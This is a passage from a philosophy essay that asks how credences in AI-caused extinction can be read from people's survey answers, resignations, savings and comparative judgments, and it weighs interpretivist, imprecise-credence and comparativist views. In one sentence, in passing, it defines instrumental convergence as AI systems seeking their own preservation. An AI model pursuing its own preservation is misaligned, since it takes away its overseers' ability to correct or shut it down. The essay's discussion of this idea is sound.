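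The price also doesn't reveal the credences of the people who trade at it. Suppose the real interest rate is 2%, and Anna and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.99 and value each doubling of their spending equally. If each saves optimally, Anna will plan for her spending to grow by about 1% a year and Ben for his to stay almost flat, because he is less sure he will be alive to enjoy it. Both will be content with the same bond at the same price. Only the amounts they save will differ, and those amounts depend on patience as well as credence.

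## Stated probabilities and how they fit what people do

Anna and Ben may own the same bonds and save almost the same amount, but when a friend asks how likely AI catastrophe is, Anna says "one percent" and Ben says "fifty". Lewis counted speech as behavior, so if the rest of Ben's life fits 1% and 50% about equally well, his answer might be enough to decide between the two probabilities.

### Answers as evidence

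Davidson and Lewis both gave interpreters reasons to take people at their word. Two principles in Lewis's 1974 paper are that a person's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that he generally tries to speak truthfully. Davidson later argued that an interpreter must presume that speakers know what they mean, because otherwise there would be nothing to interpret. So, other things being equal, an interpretation on which Ben is sincere and knows what he believes is better than one on which he is lying or confused.

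This presumption matters more for extinction than for most subjects because nothing Ben does in an ordinary week conflicts with his answer of "fifty". By contrast, if a man says he expects rain but leaves his umbrella at home, his behavior may be better evidence of what he believes than his words are.

If asked further questions, Ben might say that catastrophe is likelier than two heads in two coin tosses, that an international treaty would lower his figure to 30%, and that he can't understand how Anna stays so calm. The better these answers fit together, the harder it is to dismiss his original answer. They also provide the comparisons of confidence that Joyce wanted to add to preferences. An interpretivist can use them without treating confidence as basic, because what Ben says is part of his behavior.

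But an interpreter has to explain speech by credences and desires together, and this brings back a familiar problem. Suppose that when Ben's credence is *p* and he states *x*, his discomfort at misleading people is *h* × (*x* − *p*)², and that he gains *k* × *x* from seeming concerned. His utility is highest when

*x* = *p* + *k* / (2*h*).

We can therefore infer from his answer only the sum of his credence and a slant that depends on his motives. An answer of "fifty percent" could come from a credence of 50% with no slant or a credence of 10% with a slant of 40 points.

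An interpreter can learn about the slant by comparing the figures Ben gives to different audiences. If he gives the same figure to his wife, in an anonymous survey and in his diary, he is unlikely to be inflating it by 40 points to impress people. Paying him for accuracy wouldn't help, because he could collect only if extinction didn't happen, so a forecast of 0% would pay best whatever he believes.

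Asking Ben in front of a different audience can't reveal an honest mistake about his own credence. On an interpretivist view, his credence depends on everything he would say and do, so he can be wrong about it even if he is sincere. One person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says of people who state such odds, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." A gut feeling may well be a credence, but putting a number on it is a separate skill, and some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea.

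Ben may also have got his number from someone else. It can still be his credence, since most people's opinions about medicine and astronomy come from others. But if he has really adopted the number, he should accept that catastrophe is more likely than getting two heads in two coin tosses. If this surprises him and he withdraws the number, he was probably only repeating what he had heard.

### What people say in surveys

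The standard baseline for researchers' opinions is a fall 2023 survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

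Another 661 researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Every such outcome also counts under the general question, so it can't be more probable. Yet their answers were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Between groups this large, a gap this big in the means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. No researcher saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the two sets of answers can't both accurately report what researchers think.

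Another result is harder to explain by differences between groups, because nearly all the participants contributed to it. Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad" effects such as extinction. The same people gave an average of about 17% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, without that assumption. Some of them may not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad, and dividing 100% among several possibilities may make people assign less to each. But an interpreter who wants to take these researchers at their word still has to decide which answer to treat as their credence.

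The wording of a question can greatly change the probability people state. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of improbable events and their odds. AI researchers are probably less affected by wording, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. But if someone would say 5% when asked one way and a millionth of that when asked another, they have no settled disposition to state any number, and their answer can't show that they have a settled credence.

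More recent surveys cover smaller and less typical groups. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports the opinions of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, out of 1,090 who received the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Researchers with different credences could consistently do so, such as one with a credence of 1% who often hears estimates of 20% and one with a credence of 10% who often hears 50%.

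Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own preservation. An expert who has never considered such arguments may have no particular credence until asked for one in a survey.

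*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how quickly answers can change. In March 2026, 89 people at a Harvard book event answered the general question from the 2023 survey, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They then listened for about an hour to Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies build it, and to a moderator who raised objections. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

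If we take the midpoint of each range, the median odds rose from 1:1 to 7:3. By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 would justify that change. An hour of good arguments might deserve that much weight. But the audience may also have learned which answer the speaker considered correct, and Kestin and Soares admit that people could have felt some social pressure even in an anonymous poll. Most of the 89 people (54) didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

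The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers don't represent public opinion. Their answers may not have been settled opinions either. The poll labeled the 40–60% range "roughly a coin flip", and before the talk only 17% of the audience said they were very or completely confident in their answer.

People who state the same number may also be answering different questions. Growiec and Prettner note that "p(doom)", the usual name for these figures, typically means the probability of human extinction within this century, but some people mean the probability of extinction once AI can outperform humans at all economically valuable work. The 2023 survey's general question had no date. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put extinction at over 10%, he meant within the next decade. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the cumulative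 risk would reach about 54% by 2100, so Hubinger's "ten percent" and Ben's "fifty percent" might reflect much the same opinion, unless Hubinger thought nearly all the danger lay in the next ten years.

### Leaving and staying

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81*, attribute his departure to concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Hubinger added that the company didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI do what people want, and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

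It is tempting to conclude that Coxon must think extinction likelier than Hubinger does. But neither choice depends only on how likely extinction is. Staying is better than leaving if

value of the job + (reduction in the probability of extinction from staying × loss from extinction)

is above zero.

Two imaginary researchers each have a credence of 10% in extinction. Each would give up two years of work to keep the job and a million years to prevent certain extinction. One works on safety and thinks that staying lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, which is worth 10 years, so staying is worth 2 + 10 = 12 years. The other trains more capable models and thinks that staying raises the probability by one in 100,000. For this researcher, staying is worth 2 − 10 = −8 years, so resigning is better. Both would make the same choices if their credence were 1% or 50%, as long as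 their opinions about their own influence did not change.

Hubinger leads alignment research, and Coxon worked on training, so they could easily differ in this way while agreeing about the odds. Their colleague Samuel Marks, who recommended Coxon's post, wrote that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

The credence does matter if people think their influence is proportional to the risk. Suppose the researcher who trains models thinks staying increases the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. The expected loss from staying is then 100 × *p* years, where *p* is the credence in extinction, so this researcher should leave if *p* is above 2%. Now suppose a safety researcher would be happier elsewhere, by the equivalent of two years of work, but thinks staying reduces the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. This researcher should stay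 if *p* is above 2%. A high credence can therefore make one person leave and another stay. As with Ben's campaigning, doubling the loss from extinction halves both thresholds.

Resigning in public may also affect the risk, so someone who expects a warning to lead to regulation might resign even from a job they consider harmless. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, though Coxon could hardly have counted on so many readers. Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

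Coxon's departure is better evidence that he was sincere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors, although its reporters found people inside the companies increasingly frightened. Without Anthropic shares, Coxon had less to gain from such exaggeration. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he may have some financial interest in the industry's success, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be an unlikely way to serve that interest.

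How high a credence does such a sacrifice require? Suppose someone gives up shares worth $1 million because they think that resigning will remove a millionth of the risk of extinction. Dividing the required concern among eight billion people gives the amount this person must be willing to pay to save each life:

| Credence in extinction | Minimum value placed on each life |
|---|---|
| 1% | $12,500 |
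| 10% | $1,250 |
| 50% | $250 |

All three amounts are reasonable, since some people give thousands of dollars to charities to save one stranger. The sacrifice therefore makes it implausible that the person is only pretending to worry, but it doesn't distinguish a credence of 1% from one of 50%. Someone who resigned simply because they refused to help gamble with other people's lives might not have made any such calculation.

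### Leaders who continue

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. That is broader than extinction, but many people find it hard to believe that anyone who thinks this would keep building more powerful AI, since most people wouldn't drive across a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing.

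A driver can avoid the danger by staying off the bridge. The leader of one AI company can't avoid the danger by closing the company, because other companies will go on building AI. So his decision depends on two credences: how likely catastrophe is if his company continues, and how likely it is if his company stops. Different pairs can lead to the same decision:

| Credence if the company continues | Credence if it stops | Effect of continuing on the risk |
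|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27% | lowers it by 2 points |
| 25% | 25% | none |
| 25% | 20% | raises it by 5 points |
| 1% | 1.1% | lowers it by 0.1 points |

Leaders in the first three rows could all truthfully say "25%" while their companies continue. In the first row, continuing makes sense even if the leader cares only about preventing catastrophe. In the second, any desire for money, fame or new medicines is enough reason to continue. Only the leader in the third row has to want such things enough to outweigh five extra percentage points of risk to everyone. A leader in the last row also continues, but with a credence of 1%.

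Marks says developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. An interpreter who accepts both reasons still has to decide how much each contributes. Coxon told Axios there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, wanting to continue is part of why some leaders believe that stopping would make things worse. That would make their beliefs about rivals less reasonable, but it wouldn't show that their 25% estimate is insincere.

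A better test is what a leader would do if every rival verifiably stopped too. Fear of less responsible competitors would then no longer be a reason to continue. A leader who still wanted to build the most powerful systems as quickly as possible would have to have a credence much lower than 25%, or care surprisingly little about catastrophe. Some people in the industry have asked for something like a joint stop. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favors binding rules that could require every company to move more carefully. These requests fit people who have a high credence and fear falling behind. If they came from a company's leaders, they would also fit the critics' theory that established companies want rules that keep out competitors.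 A leader's support for regulation is therefore weaker evidence of a high credence than stopping when the others did.

### Savings, shelters and family plans

Some people do change their private lives because of AI. Soares, who spoke at the Harvard event, hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, in a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. At a steady risk of 50% per decade, someone 25 years from retirement would have about an 18% chance of reaching it, so saving for it would make little sense.

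Soares's untouched account seems to link credence and behavior more clearly than anything in Ben's life does, but only when combined with Soares's explanation. InternetUA's *"Усі загинуть": експерт із безпеки ШІ пояснив* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that he opened the account while he worked at Google. Americans generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so an interpreter who saw only the account would learn nothing about what Soares expects. He could have saved in some other way, but we need his explanation to connect the untouched account with extinction, so we can't use the account to check what he says.

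According to the same report, Elon Musk also doubts the point of saving for retirement, but because he expects AI and robots to produce so much that nobody will need savings. As with bond prices, expecting extinction and expecting abundance can lead to the same financial decision.

The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, republished a Business Insider article by Rob Price about people in Silicon Valley who had changed their plans because of AI. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who saw no advantage in a prepaid wager, says he has less money each year. Another person couldn't imagine leaving money in an account until the age of 60, when the world would be so different. That reluctance to save could come from fear of catastrophe, but it could equally come from expecting great wealth or upheaval.

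The most detailed account is of a young AI safety researcher whom Price calls Henry. Henry thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. He gives a third of his income to AI safety organizations, and he has sworn off dating to devote himself to the work. He was also planning to spend less than $10,000 on a shelter against engineered diseases, a tent with filtered air and three years of food.

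Each of these choices reflects a different belief. The shelter would be useless in a catastrophe that no one could survive, so it shows that Henry takes seriously one that some people could. The donations depend on how much he thinks the organizations can achieve. He says he gave up dating because his work could help save the future, though an interpreter might think he expects to have no future. Without his explanations, an interpreter could easily misread all of these choices. The article also mentions people who froze many of their eggs as part of living more wildly while they could, although freezing eggs would normally suggest that someone expects to have children years from now.

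Journalists look for people who have changed their lives in striking ways, so these stories don't show how often someone who says "fifty percent" acts on it. Annapurna (2026) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two people to reply said they had. One was being more careful with money because of AI, and argued that even people who think they have an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare to survive, since they would then have decades left to live.

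If each doubling of spending is worth the same to someone, an extra dollar matters five times as much when they have only a fifth as much to spend. Leaving aside interest and impatience, even someone who is 80% confident they will die before retirement should still save if they would otherwise have to retire on less than a fifth of what they spend now. So continuing to pay into a pension doesn't prove that Ben's "fifty percent" is insincere.

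### Language models that answer "10%"

In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. If stating a number were enough to have a credence, all these models would have credences in AI catastrophe, and they would agree much more closely than the experts do. Kauk says that "model outputs are not beliefs" and thinks the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys. Of the explanations given with the answers, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Interpretivists can accept that a machine could have beliefs, but they would want to know whether a model that answers "10%" also treats catastrophe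 as likelier than four heads in four tosses of a fair coin, changes its answer sensibly when it gets relevant news, and takes the risk into account when it plans. The survey answers don't show any of this, and neither does the answer of a person who merely repeats the 10% they have read that experts give.

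## What a wide remaining range would show

Ben's answer of "fifty" may not settle his credence, and his saving is consistent with every figure from 0% to 72% for a catastrophe within 25 years. An interpreter can try to narrow this range by applying the principle of charity, asking what someone in Ben's position could reasonably want and believe. If many figures still remain, either Ben's credence is unsettled or interpretivism is wrong about what credences are.

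### How far charity narrows the range

Ben values a unit next year at 0.95 units today, which could reflect impatience, fear of catastrophe or both. Suppose a reasonable discount factor lies between 0.97 and 1, since anyone with a lower one would be neglecting their own future and anyone with a higher one would want to put off every pleasure. Ben's hazard is then between 2.1% (1 − 0.95/0.97) and 5%. If it is the same every year, his credence in catastrophe within 25 years is between 41% and 72%.

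That range includes 50% and excludes 1%, which is just what Ben's friends would have hoped. But it depends heavily on the number 0.97. The table shows what other limits imply for Ben, and for a saver who values a unit next year at 0.97 units today:

| Lowest reasonable discount factor | Ben's credence | The other saver's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% to 72% | 0% to 53% |
| 0.96 | 23% to 72% | 0% to 53% |
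| 0.97 | 41% to 72% | 0% to 53% |
| 0.98 | 54% to 72% | 23% to 53% |
| 0.99 | 64% to 72% | 40% to 53% |

Each change of 0.01 in the limit moves the bottom of Ben's range by at least 10 points. With a limit of 0.98, charity would rule out the figure Ben himself states.

Most people would find a craving for mud unreasonable, but hardly anyone has an opinion on whether a discount factor of 0.96 is reasonable. The typical Adventist in the experiment with Camping's followers wanted $7 in four weeks to give up $5 now. At that rate, a dollar in a year would be worth about one cent today. People don't generally plan their pensions at that rate, but those who make such choices are not obviously unreasonable, so it is hard to insist that a reasonable person's discount factor must be 0.97 rather than 0.96.

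Anna's case makes the problem worse. She pays the same share of her salary into the same pension as Ben, and if she also values a unit next year at 0.95, the same limit gives her a credence of at least 41%. Her friends, who put her credence at 1%, would then be badly wrong. An interpreter who trusts them will drop the limit for Anna and call her slightly impatient, but then Ben may be slightly impatient too.

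Charity also applies to beliefs, and for most people it favors the opposite interpretation. A teacher who has changed nothing in his life because of AI would be unusual if he thought there was a 3% chance of catastrophe every year. The interpreter has to weigh that oddity against the oddity of a discount factor of 0.95, and the principle of charity provides no rule for comparing the two.

Limits on reasonable belief work well where the evidence is decisive, as with the mortality tables, but badly for AI catastrophe. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. If we count all of those answers as reasonable for the next 25 years, a period the question didn't mention, the top of Ben's range falls only from 72% to 70%. Some of these researchers may be reasoning badly, as Camping's many followers were. But to exclude the unreasonable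 answers, an interpreter has to say which they are, and that means taking a side in the dispute about AI.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* mentions two further ways to break such ties. Robert Williams recommends ascribing the attitudes that make a person most responsive to reasons, which would help if the reasons clearly favored one figure for AI catastrophe. Lewis, writing about the meanings of words, held that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for a word's meaning. For instance, a word that speakers have applied only to green things means "green" rather than "green until 2100 and blue afterwards". But rival probability functions needn't differ in naturalness, since one that gives catastrophe 41% is no more natural than one that gives it 72%.

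### What is true on every acceptable interpretation

Suppose the principle of charity can't narrow the range any further, and every credence from 41% to 72% is still equally acceptable. An interpretivist can conclude that Ben's credence is indeterminate and still say a good deal about him. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) compares sets of probability functions with supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. On that theory, a man is determinately bald if he counts as bald wherever we could acceptably draw the line. If he counts as bald on only some acceptable lines, it is indeterminate whether he is bald.

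In the same way, it is true that Ben thinks catastrophe is more likely than two heads in two coin tosses, because all the acceptable credences are above 25%. It is false that his credence is 1%. The claims that he thinks catastrophe is more likely than not and that his credence is 50% are neither true nor false.

Some comparisons between people can be true even when both ranges are very wide. Suppose it would take a report with a likelihood ratio of at least 10 to make Ben resign, and one of at least 30 to make Anna resign. If both have the same credence threshold for resigning, Ben's present odds are three times Anna's, whatever that threshold is. If it is 90%, for instance, Ben's credence is 47% and Anna's is 23%. So "Ben is more worried than Anna" can be true even though neither has a determinate credence, provided it is reasonable to give them the same threshold.

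Ben's credence is some exact number on every acceptable interpretation, so the theory implies that he has an exact credence. Awkwardly, it also implies that it isn't true of any particular number that it is his credence.

### A set of probabilities in place of one

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this consequence shows that we have misdescribed the state. In *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, he points out that the way people use the words "Mount Everest" doesn't settle exactly where the mountain ends. The sentence "Mount Everest has sharp boundaries" is false in English but would be true in any precise language, so it is wrong to say that we speak some precise language and that it is unsettled which. Likewise, if a range of probability functions fits Ben equally well, each of them misrepresents him, and the set of them describes him better. On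 this view, Ben has no exact credence, and his credence runs from 41% to 72%.

The difference should show up in how people choose. Suppose Ben has been offered a job in AI safety that is the better choice if his credence in AI catastrophe is above 50% and the worse one if it is below. If he has one probability function and it is unsettled which, it is neither true nor false that he should take the job by his own lights, but that doesn't predict what he will do. If his state is a set of probability functions that disagree about the job, we can expect him to have trouble deciding. He may put off the decision, or lean toward the job on Monday and against it on Thursday. A slightly higher salary would settle the matter for someone with an exact credence who was indifferent, but not for Ben. Schwarz thinks sets may help explain why people are sometimes reluctant and inconsistent in their decisions.

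This is convincing for some wide ranges and not for others. Ben's range came from his saving, which fits a credence of 41% with a discount factor of 0.97 as well as it fits a credence of 72% with a discount factor of 1. He doesn't hesitate over his pension. A set that represents him has to keep each credence with its own discount factor, because a man with a credence of 72% and a discount factor of 0.97 would value next year's unit at only 0.92 and save less than Ben does. Every pair then fits all of his saving, so there is no reluctance for the set to explain. But if Ben's reactions to alarming reports depended on his mood, different probability functions would fit different things he did, and Schwarz's description would seem right.

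Schwarz objects to averaging a set into one number because the average changes in mysterious ways when news arrives. Suppose a set contains two functions, which put catastrophe at 10% and 50%, so the average is 30%. Then a report appears that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the 10% becomes 25% and the 50% becomes 75%, so the new average is 50%. But someone with an exact credence of 30% would move to 56% after the same report. The average therefore isn't a credence that the person is reasoning with.

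The set may itself be too precise. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, contrasts marbles with clouds. A marble has an exact mass, even if our scales can't measure it exactly, but a cloud doesn't, because it has no exact edge. Many credences are like clouds, and a range from exactly 41% to exactly 72% gives such a credence exact edges it doesn't have. Ben's lower edge comes from the limit of 0.97, and a limit of 0.969 would have put it at 39%. Lyon therefore treats both single functions and sets as imperfect models of a vague state, and combines them in a third model, a "fuzzy" set.

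### Should a charitable interpreter choose the set?

A set of credences might also be the most charitable interpretation of Ben, even if his dispositions don't require one. Lyon describes an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion. Someone who draws a ball at random should have a credence of 30% that it is black. For blue, the evidence only rules out anything above 70%. Some philosophers think a person may pick any figure from 0% to 70%, while others think the only reasonable credence is the whole range. The second view rests on the principle that unspecific evidence calls for an unspecific credence. Lyon finds this principle very plausible but knows of no argument for or against it.

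Ben's evidence about AI catastrophe is surely no more specific than evidence about an urn. If the principle is right, a charitable interpreter should ascribe to Ben a wide imprecise credence rather than 41%, 72% or any number between them. This could be the single best interpretation, in which case Ben's state would be determinate.

However, imprecise credences can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers Ben a bet on the urn that loses him $10 if the ball is blue and wins him $15 if it isn't, and then a second bet that wins him $15 if it is blue and loses him $10 if it isn't. Together they guarantee him $5. With an exact credence in blue, he would accept at least one of them, because the first is favorable for any credence below 60% and the second for any above 40%. With a credence of 0% to 70%, he could refuse both, because the first loses $2.50 on average at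 70% and the second is certain to lose $10 at 0%. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* uses choices like these to argue that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

Elga's argument does little to narrow the interpretation of Ben. He isn't perfectly rational, and nobody could pay him for a correct bet on extinction, so being imprecise about it won't cost him a sure $5. Schwarz raises a different doubt about whether charity favors attributing a set of credences. He accepts that an exact credence based on thin evidence is somewhat arbitrary, but sees nothing wrong with that. People's desires are even more arbitrary, and someone with radically imprecise desires would find it hard to act sensibly. If Schwarz is right, exact credences are reasonable too, and charity rules out neither the set nor any exact figure inside it.

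Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, thinks this may be a dispute about notation. When we call a pizza fourteen inches wide, we use the number as a convenient label for one of its physical properties, without supposing that the pizza has some mysterious relation to the number. On the theory of mind that Carr explores, beliefs and desires are clusters of dispositions, which we similarly label with propositions and probabilities. We could record Ben's opinion as a set of probability functions, or as a belief that the probability of catastrophe is between 41% and 72%. Carr argues that if this theory is correct, such beliefs about probability, precise credences and imprecise credences do not differ psychologically, so nobody is irrational merely for having one kind rather than another.

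On Carr's view, it would be pointless to ask whether Ben's mind contains one function or many, but 1% and 50% would still be different opinions in someone whose dispositions distinguish them. If Anna and Ben had all the same dispositions, there would be only one thing to measure, and it would be inconsistent to call it "1%" in her and "50%" in him.

### The objection that the theory has failed

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept indeterminacy only where the person's own beliefs are indeterminate, as they may be about heaps, clouds or tomorrow's rain. They think that if Ben's credence is really 50%, a theory that also permits 1% has failed.

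Hattiangadi and Stefánsson require any theory that explains beliefs in physical terms to show why an exact physical duplicate of Ben couldn't have a credence of 1%. A theory whose principles permit both figures hasn't shown this, so it hasn't explained what makes Ben's credence 50%. They consider it "foolhardy" to share Lewis's hope for further constraints, given the trilemma facing existing decision theories.

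Their objection depends on whether Ben has a determinate credence. His friends' confidence that he does is some evidence, but such confidence is a poor guide on AI catastrophe, because slight changes of wording can change people's answers enormously. The objection is more persuasive for a forecaster who has studied AI for years, gives the same figure however the question is worded, and revises it in small steps as news comes in. It would be very odd to say there is no fact about what this person thinks.

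An interpretivist can agree, because an interpreter may use a steady answer and sensible revisions as evidence. The stronger the case that someone has a determinate credence, the more evidence an interpreter tends to have for ascribing one. To refute interpretivism, its critics need an example of someone who clearly has a determinate credence that none of the admissible facts reflect, and it is hard to describe such a person without mentioning a fact that reveals the credence.

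The missing fact might be about experience. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that some philosophers think what people believe depends partly on what their experience is like. Perhaps Ben feels dread at the thought of 2060 and Anna doesn't. But dread grows with both how bad and how likely a prospect seems, so it is as ambiguous as a donation or a resignation. A feeling of confidence would be more useful, if people have such feelings and they differ between a credence of 41% and one of 72%.

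### A monk with beliefs and no preferences

Eriksson and Hájek describe a Zen monk who is sure that the mountain across the valley is Everest but is indifferent among all things. He seems to be the example the critics need. The two philosophers concluded that no account that ties credences to preferences by definition can be right, and they recommended treating credence as a basic notion.

An interpreter who has only the monk's preferences can't work out the monk's credences at all. Ramsey's formula calculates a credence by dividing one difference in desirability by another, and for the monk both differences are 0, so the credence could be anything.

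Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, grants that such a monk is conceivable. Two monks, Zee and Zed, could both be indifferent to everything but have different credences. Their preferences would be the same, so a person's present preferences don't always determine that person's credences. Elliott thinks the example establishes only this, and that we don't need monks to establish it. Even if everyone must prefer something to something else, most decision theories allow some patterns of preference that fit several sets of credences. Ben's attitude to money is one such pattern, because he is indifferent to money where extinction is concerned.

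Interpretivists have two replies to the monk example. They can say there is no fact about which credences he has, but this is hard to accept when he is looking straight at a mountain. Or they can appeal to charity. Light from Everest reaches the monk's eyes, he has presumably seen a map, and it would be unreasonable for him to think he was looking at another mountain. Elliott prefers the second reply, which agrees with what Lewis and others in his tradition have always said about evidence.

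The reply works because the monk's evidence is very good. If Zee and Zed had spent the winter reading the literature on AI risk, and one had ended with a credence of 1% and the other with 50%, we could not use charity to work out which was which. An interpretivist would have to go back to saying there is no fact of the matter, or look at what the monks would do in other circumstances.

Ramsey's own view offers a way to do the latter. As Elliott reads him, Ramsey took a belief to be a cause of preferences, not just a fact about them, and its degree to be how strongly it would influence them in suitable circumstances. A magnet has a certain strength even with no iron nearby. Zed's credence of 50% could likewise be the state that would make him campaign for regulation if he came to care about humanity. Eriksson and Hájek's doubt about coaxing applies here, since a monk who came to care about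 humanity might also change his opinions. But on Ramsey's view, the credence would already exist before any such change.

The monk also matters less to someone who isn't analyzing a concept. Elliott points out that a philosopher could propose that having a certain credence is in fact having certain dispositions, while admitting that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't require it. Our being able to conceive of the monk wouldn't refute that proposal, just as our being able to conceive of water that isn't H₂O doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. The proposal might be refuted if such a monk actually existed.

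Taking credence as basic also has a drawback, because it doesn't by itself explain why Ben's state deserves the number 50% rather than 45%, or any number at all. Elliott thinks a good account of what credences are should help explain this. Preferences do help, because Ramsey's method ties each credence to how far the value of a gamble lies between the values of its prizes. If credences of 0.5 and 0.6 were just two basic conditions a person might be in, nothing would explain why the second is a stronger belief. A primitivist needs some structure among beliefs themselves to explain this.

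### Judging what is likelier than what

Comparativists locate that structure in judgments that one thing is at least as likely as another. As Konek explains in *Comparative Probabilities*, they hold that having a credence consists in having such judgments, and that the numbers come from theorems about how the judgments fit together. Konek proposes a new version, epistemic interpretivism, which keeps the interpretivist's idea of a best interpretation but applies it to a person's comparative judgments rather than their behavior.

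This change matters because comparativists don't agree about what the judgments are. Savage and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated them as preferences. To think rain likelier than snow is, roughly, to prefer a dollar bet on rain to a dollar bet on snow. On that definition, Ben considers extinction less likely than ten heads in ten tosses, because he could collect on a bet on the coins but not on a bet on extinction. Jeffrey and Joyce treated the judgments as opinions that help to explain preferences but are separate from them, so two people who were indifferent to everything could still differ in their judgments. We can learn about extinction only from comparisons of this second kind.

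Ranking possibilities by likelihood doesn't always determine a person's exact credences. Suppose Ben divides the possibilities for this century into catastrophe, flourishing and muddling through. He thinks catastrophe is the most likely of the three, followed by flourishing and then muddling through, but less likely than the other two together. That settles the order of every combination of the three. Yet his credence in catastrophe could be anything between a third and a half, since 35%, 33% and 32% give the same order as 49%, 26% and 25%. Elliott warns that anyone who thinks the numbers represent only the order would have to revise many theories of rational belief and decision, because those theories treat such differences as real.

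Comparisons with coin tosses, which could narrow Ben's range on Joyce's theory, would also remove this slack. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, which we can group into an event with almost any probability. If each comparison halves the remaining range, ten answers narrow it to about 0.1 percentage points. Because Ben isn't choosing anything, how much he dreads extinction makes no difference, and the trade-off between credence and utility that undermined every other method doesn't arise.

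The method works only if Ben has an opinion about every comparison, and he probably doesn't. Konek, for example, has no opinion about whether copper costing more than £2 a pound in 2025 is likelier than nickel costing more than £3, which is different from thinking them equally likely. We can tell a missing opinion from a tie by changing one side of the comparison slightly. If Ben thought catastrophe exactly as likely as heads, he would think it likelier than an event with a 49% chance and less likely than one with a 51% chance. If he can't say how catastrophe compares with any of the three, he has no opinion in that range.

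Suppose he is sure that catastrophe is likelier than an event with a 25% chance and less likely than one with a 75% chance, but has no opinion on how it compares with events in between. No single probability function matches these comparisons, because any single function would rank catastrophe against all the coin events. But if his comparisons meet certain conditions, there is a set of functions such that he thinks one thing at least as likely as another exactly when every function in the set assigns the first at least as high a probability as the second. His credence is then imprecise, ranging from 25% to 75%. This range is wide because he lacks certain opinions, whereas the range inferred from his saving was wide because an interpreter couldn't separate his opinions from his impatience.

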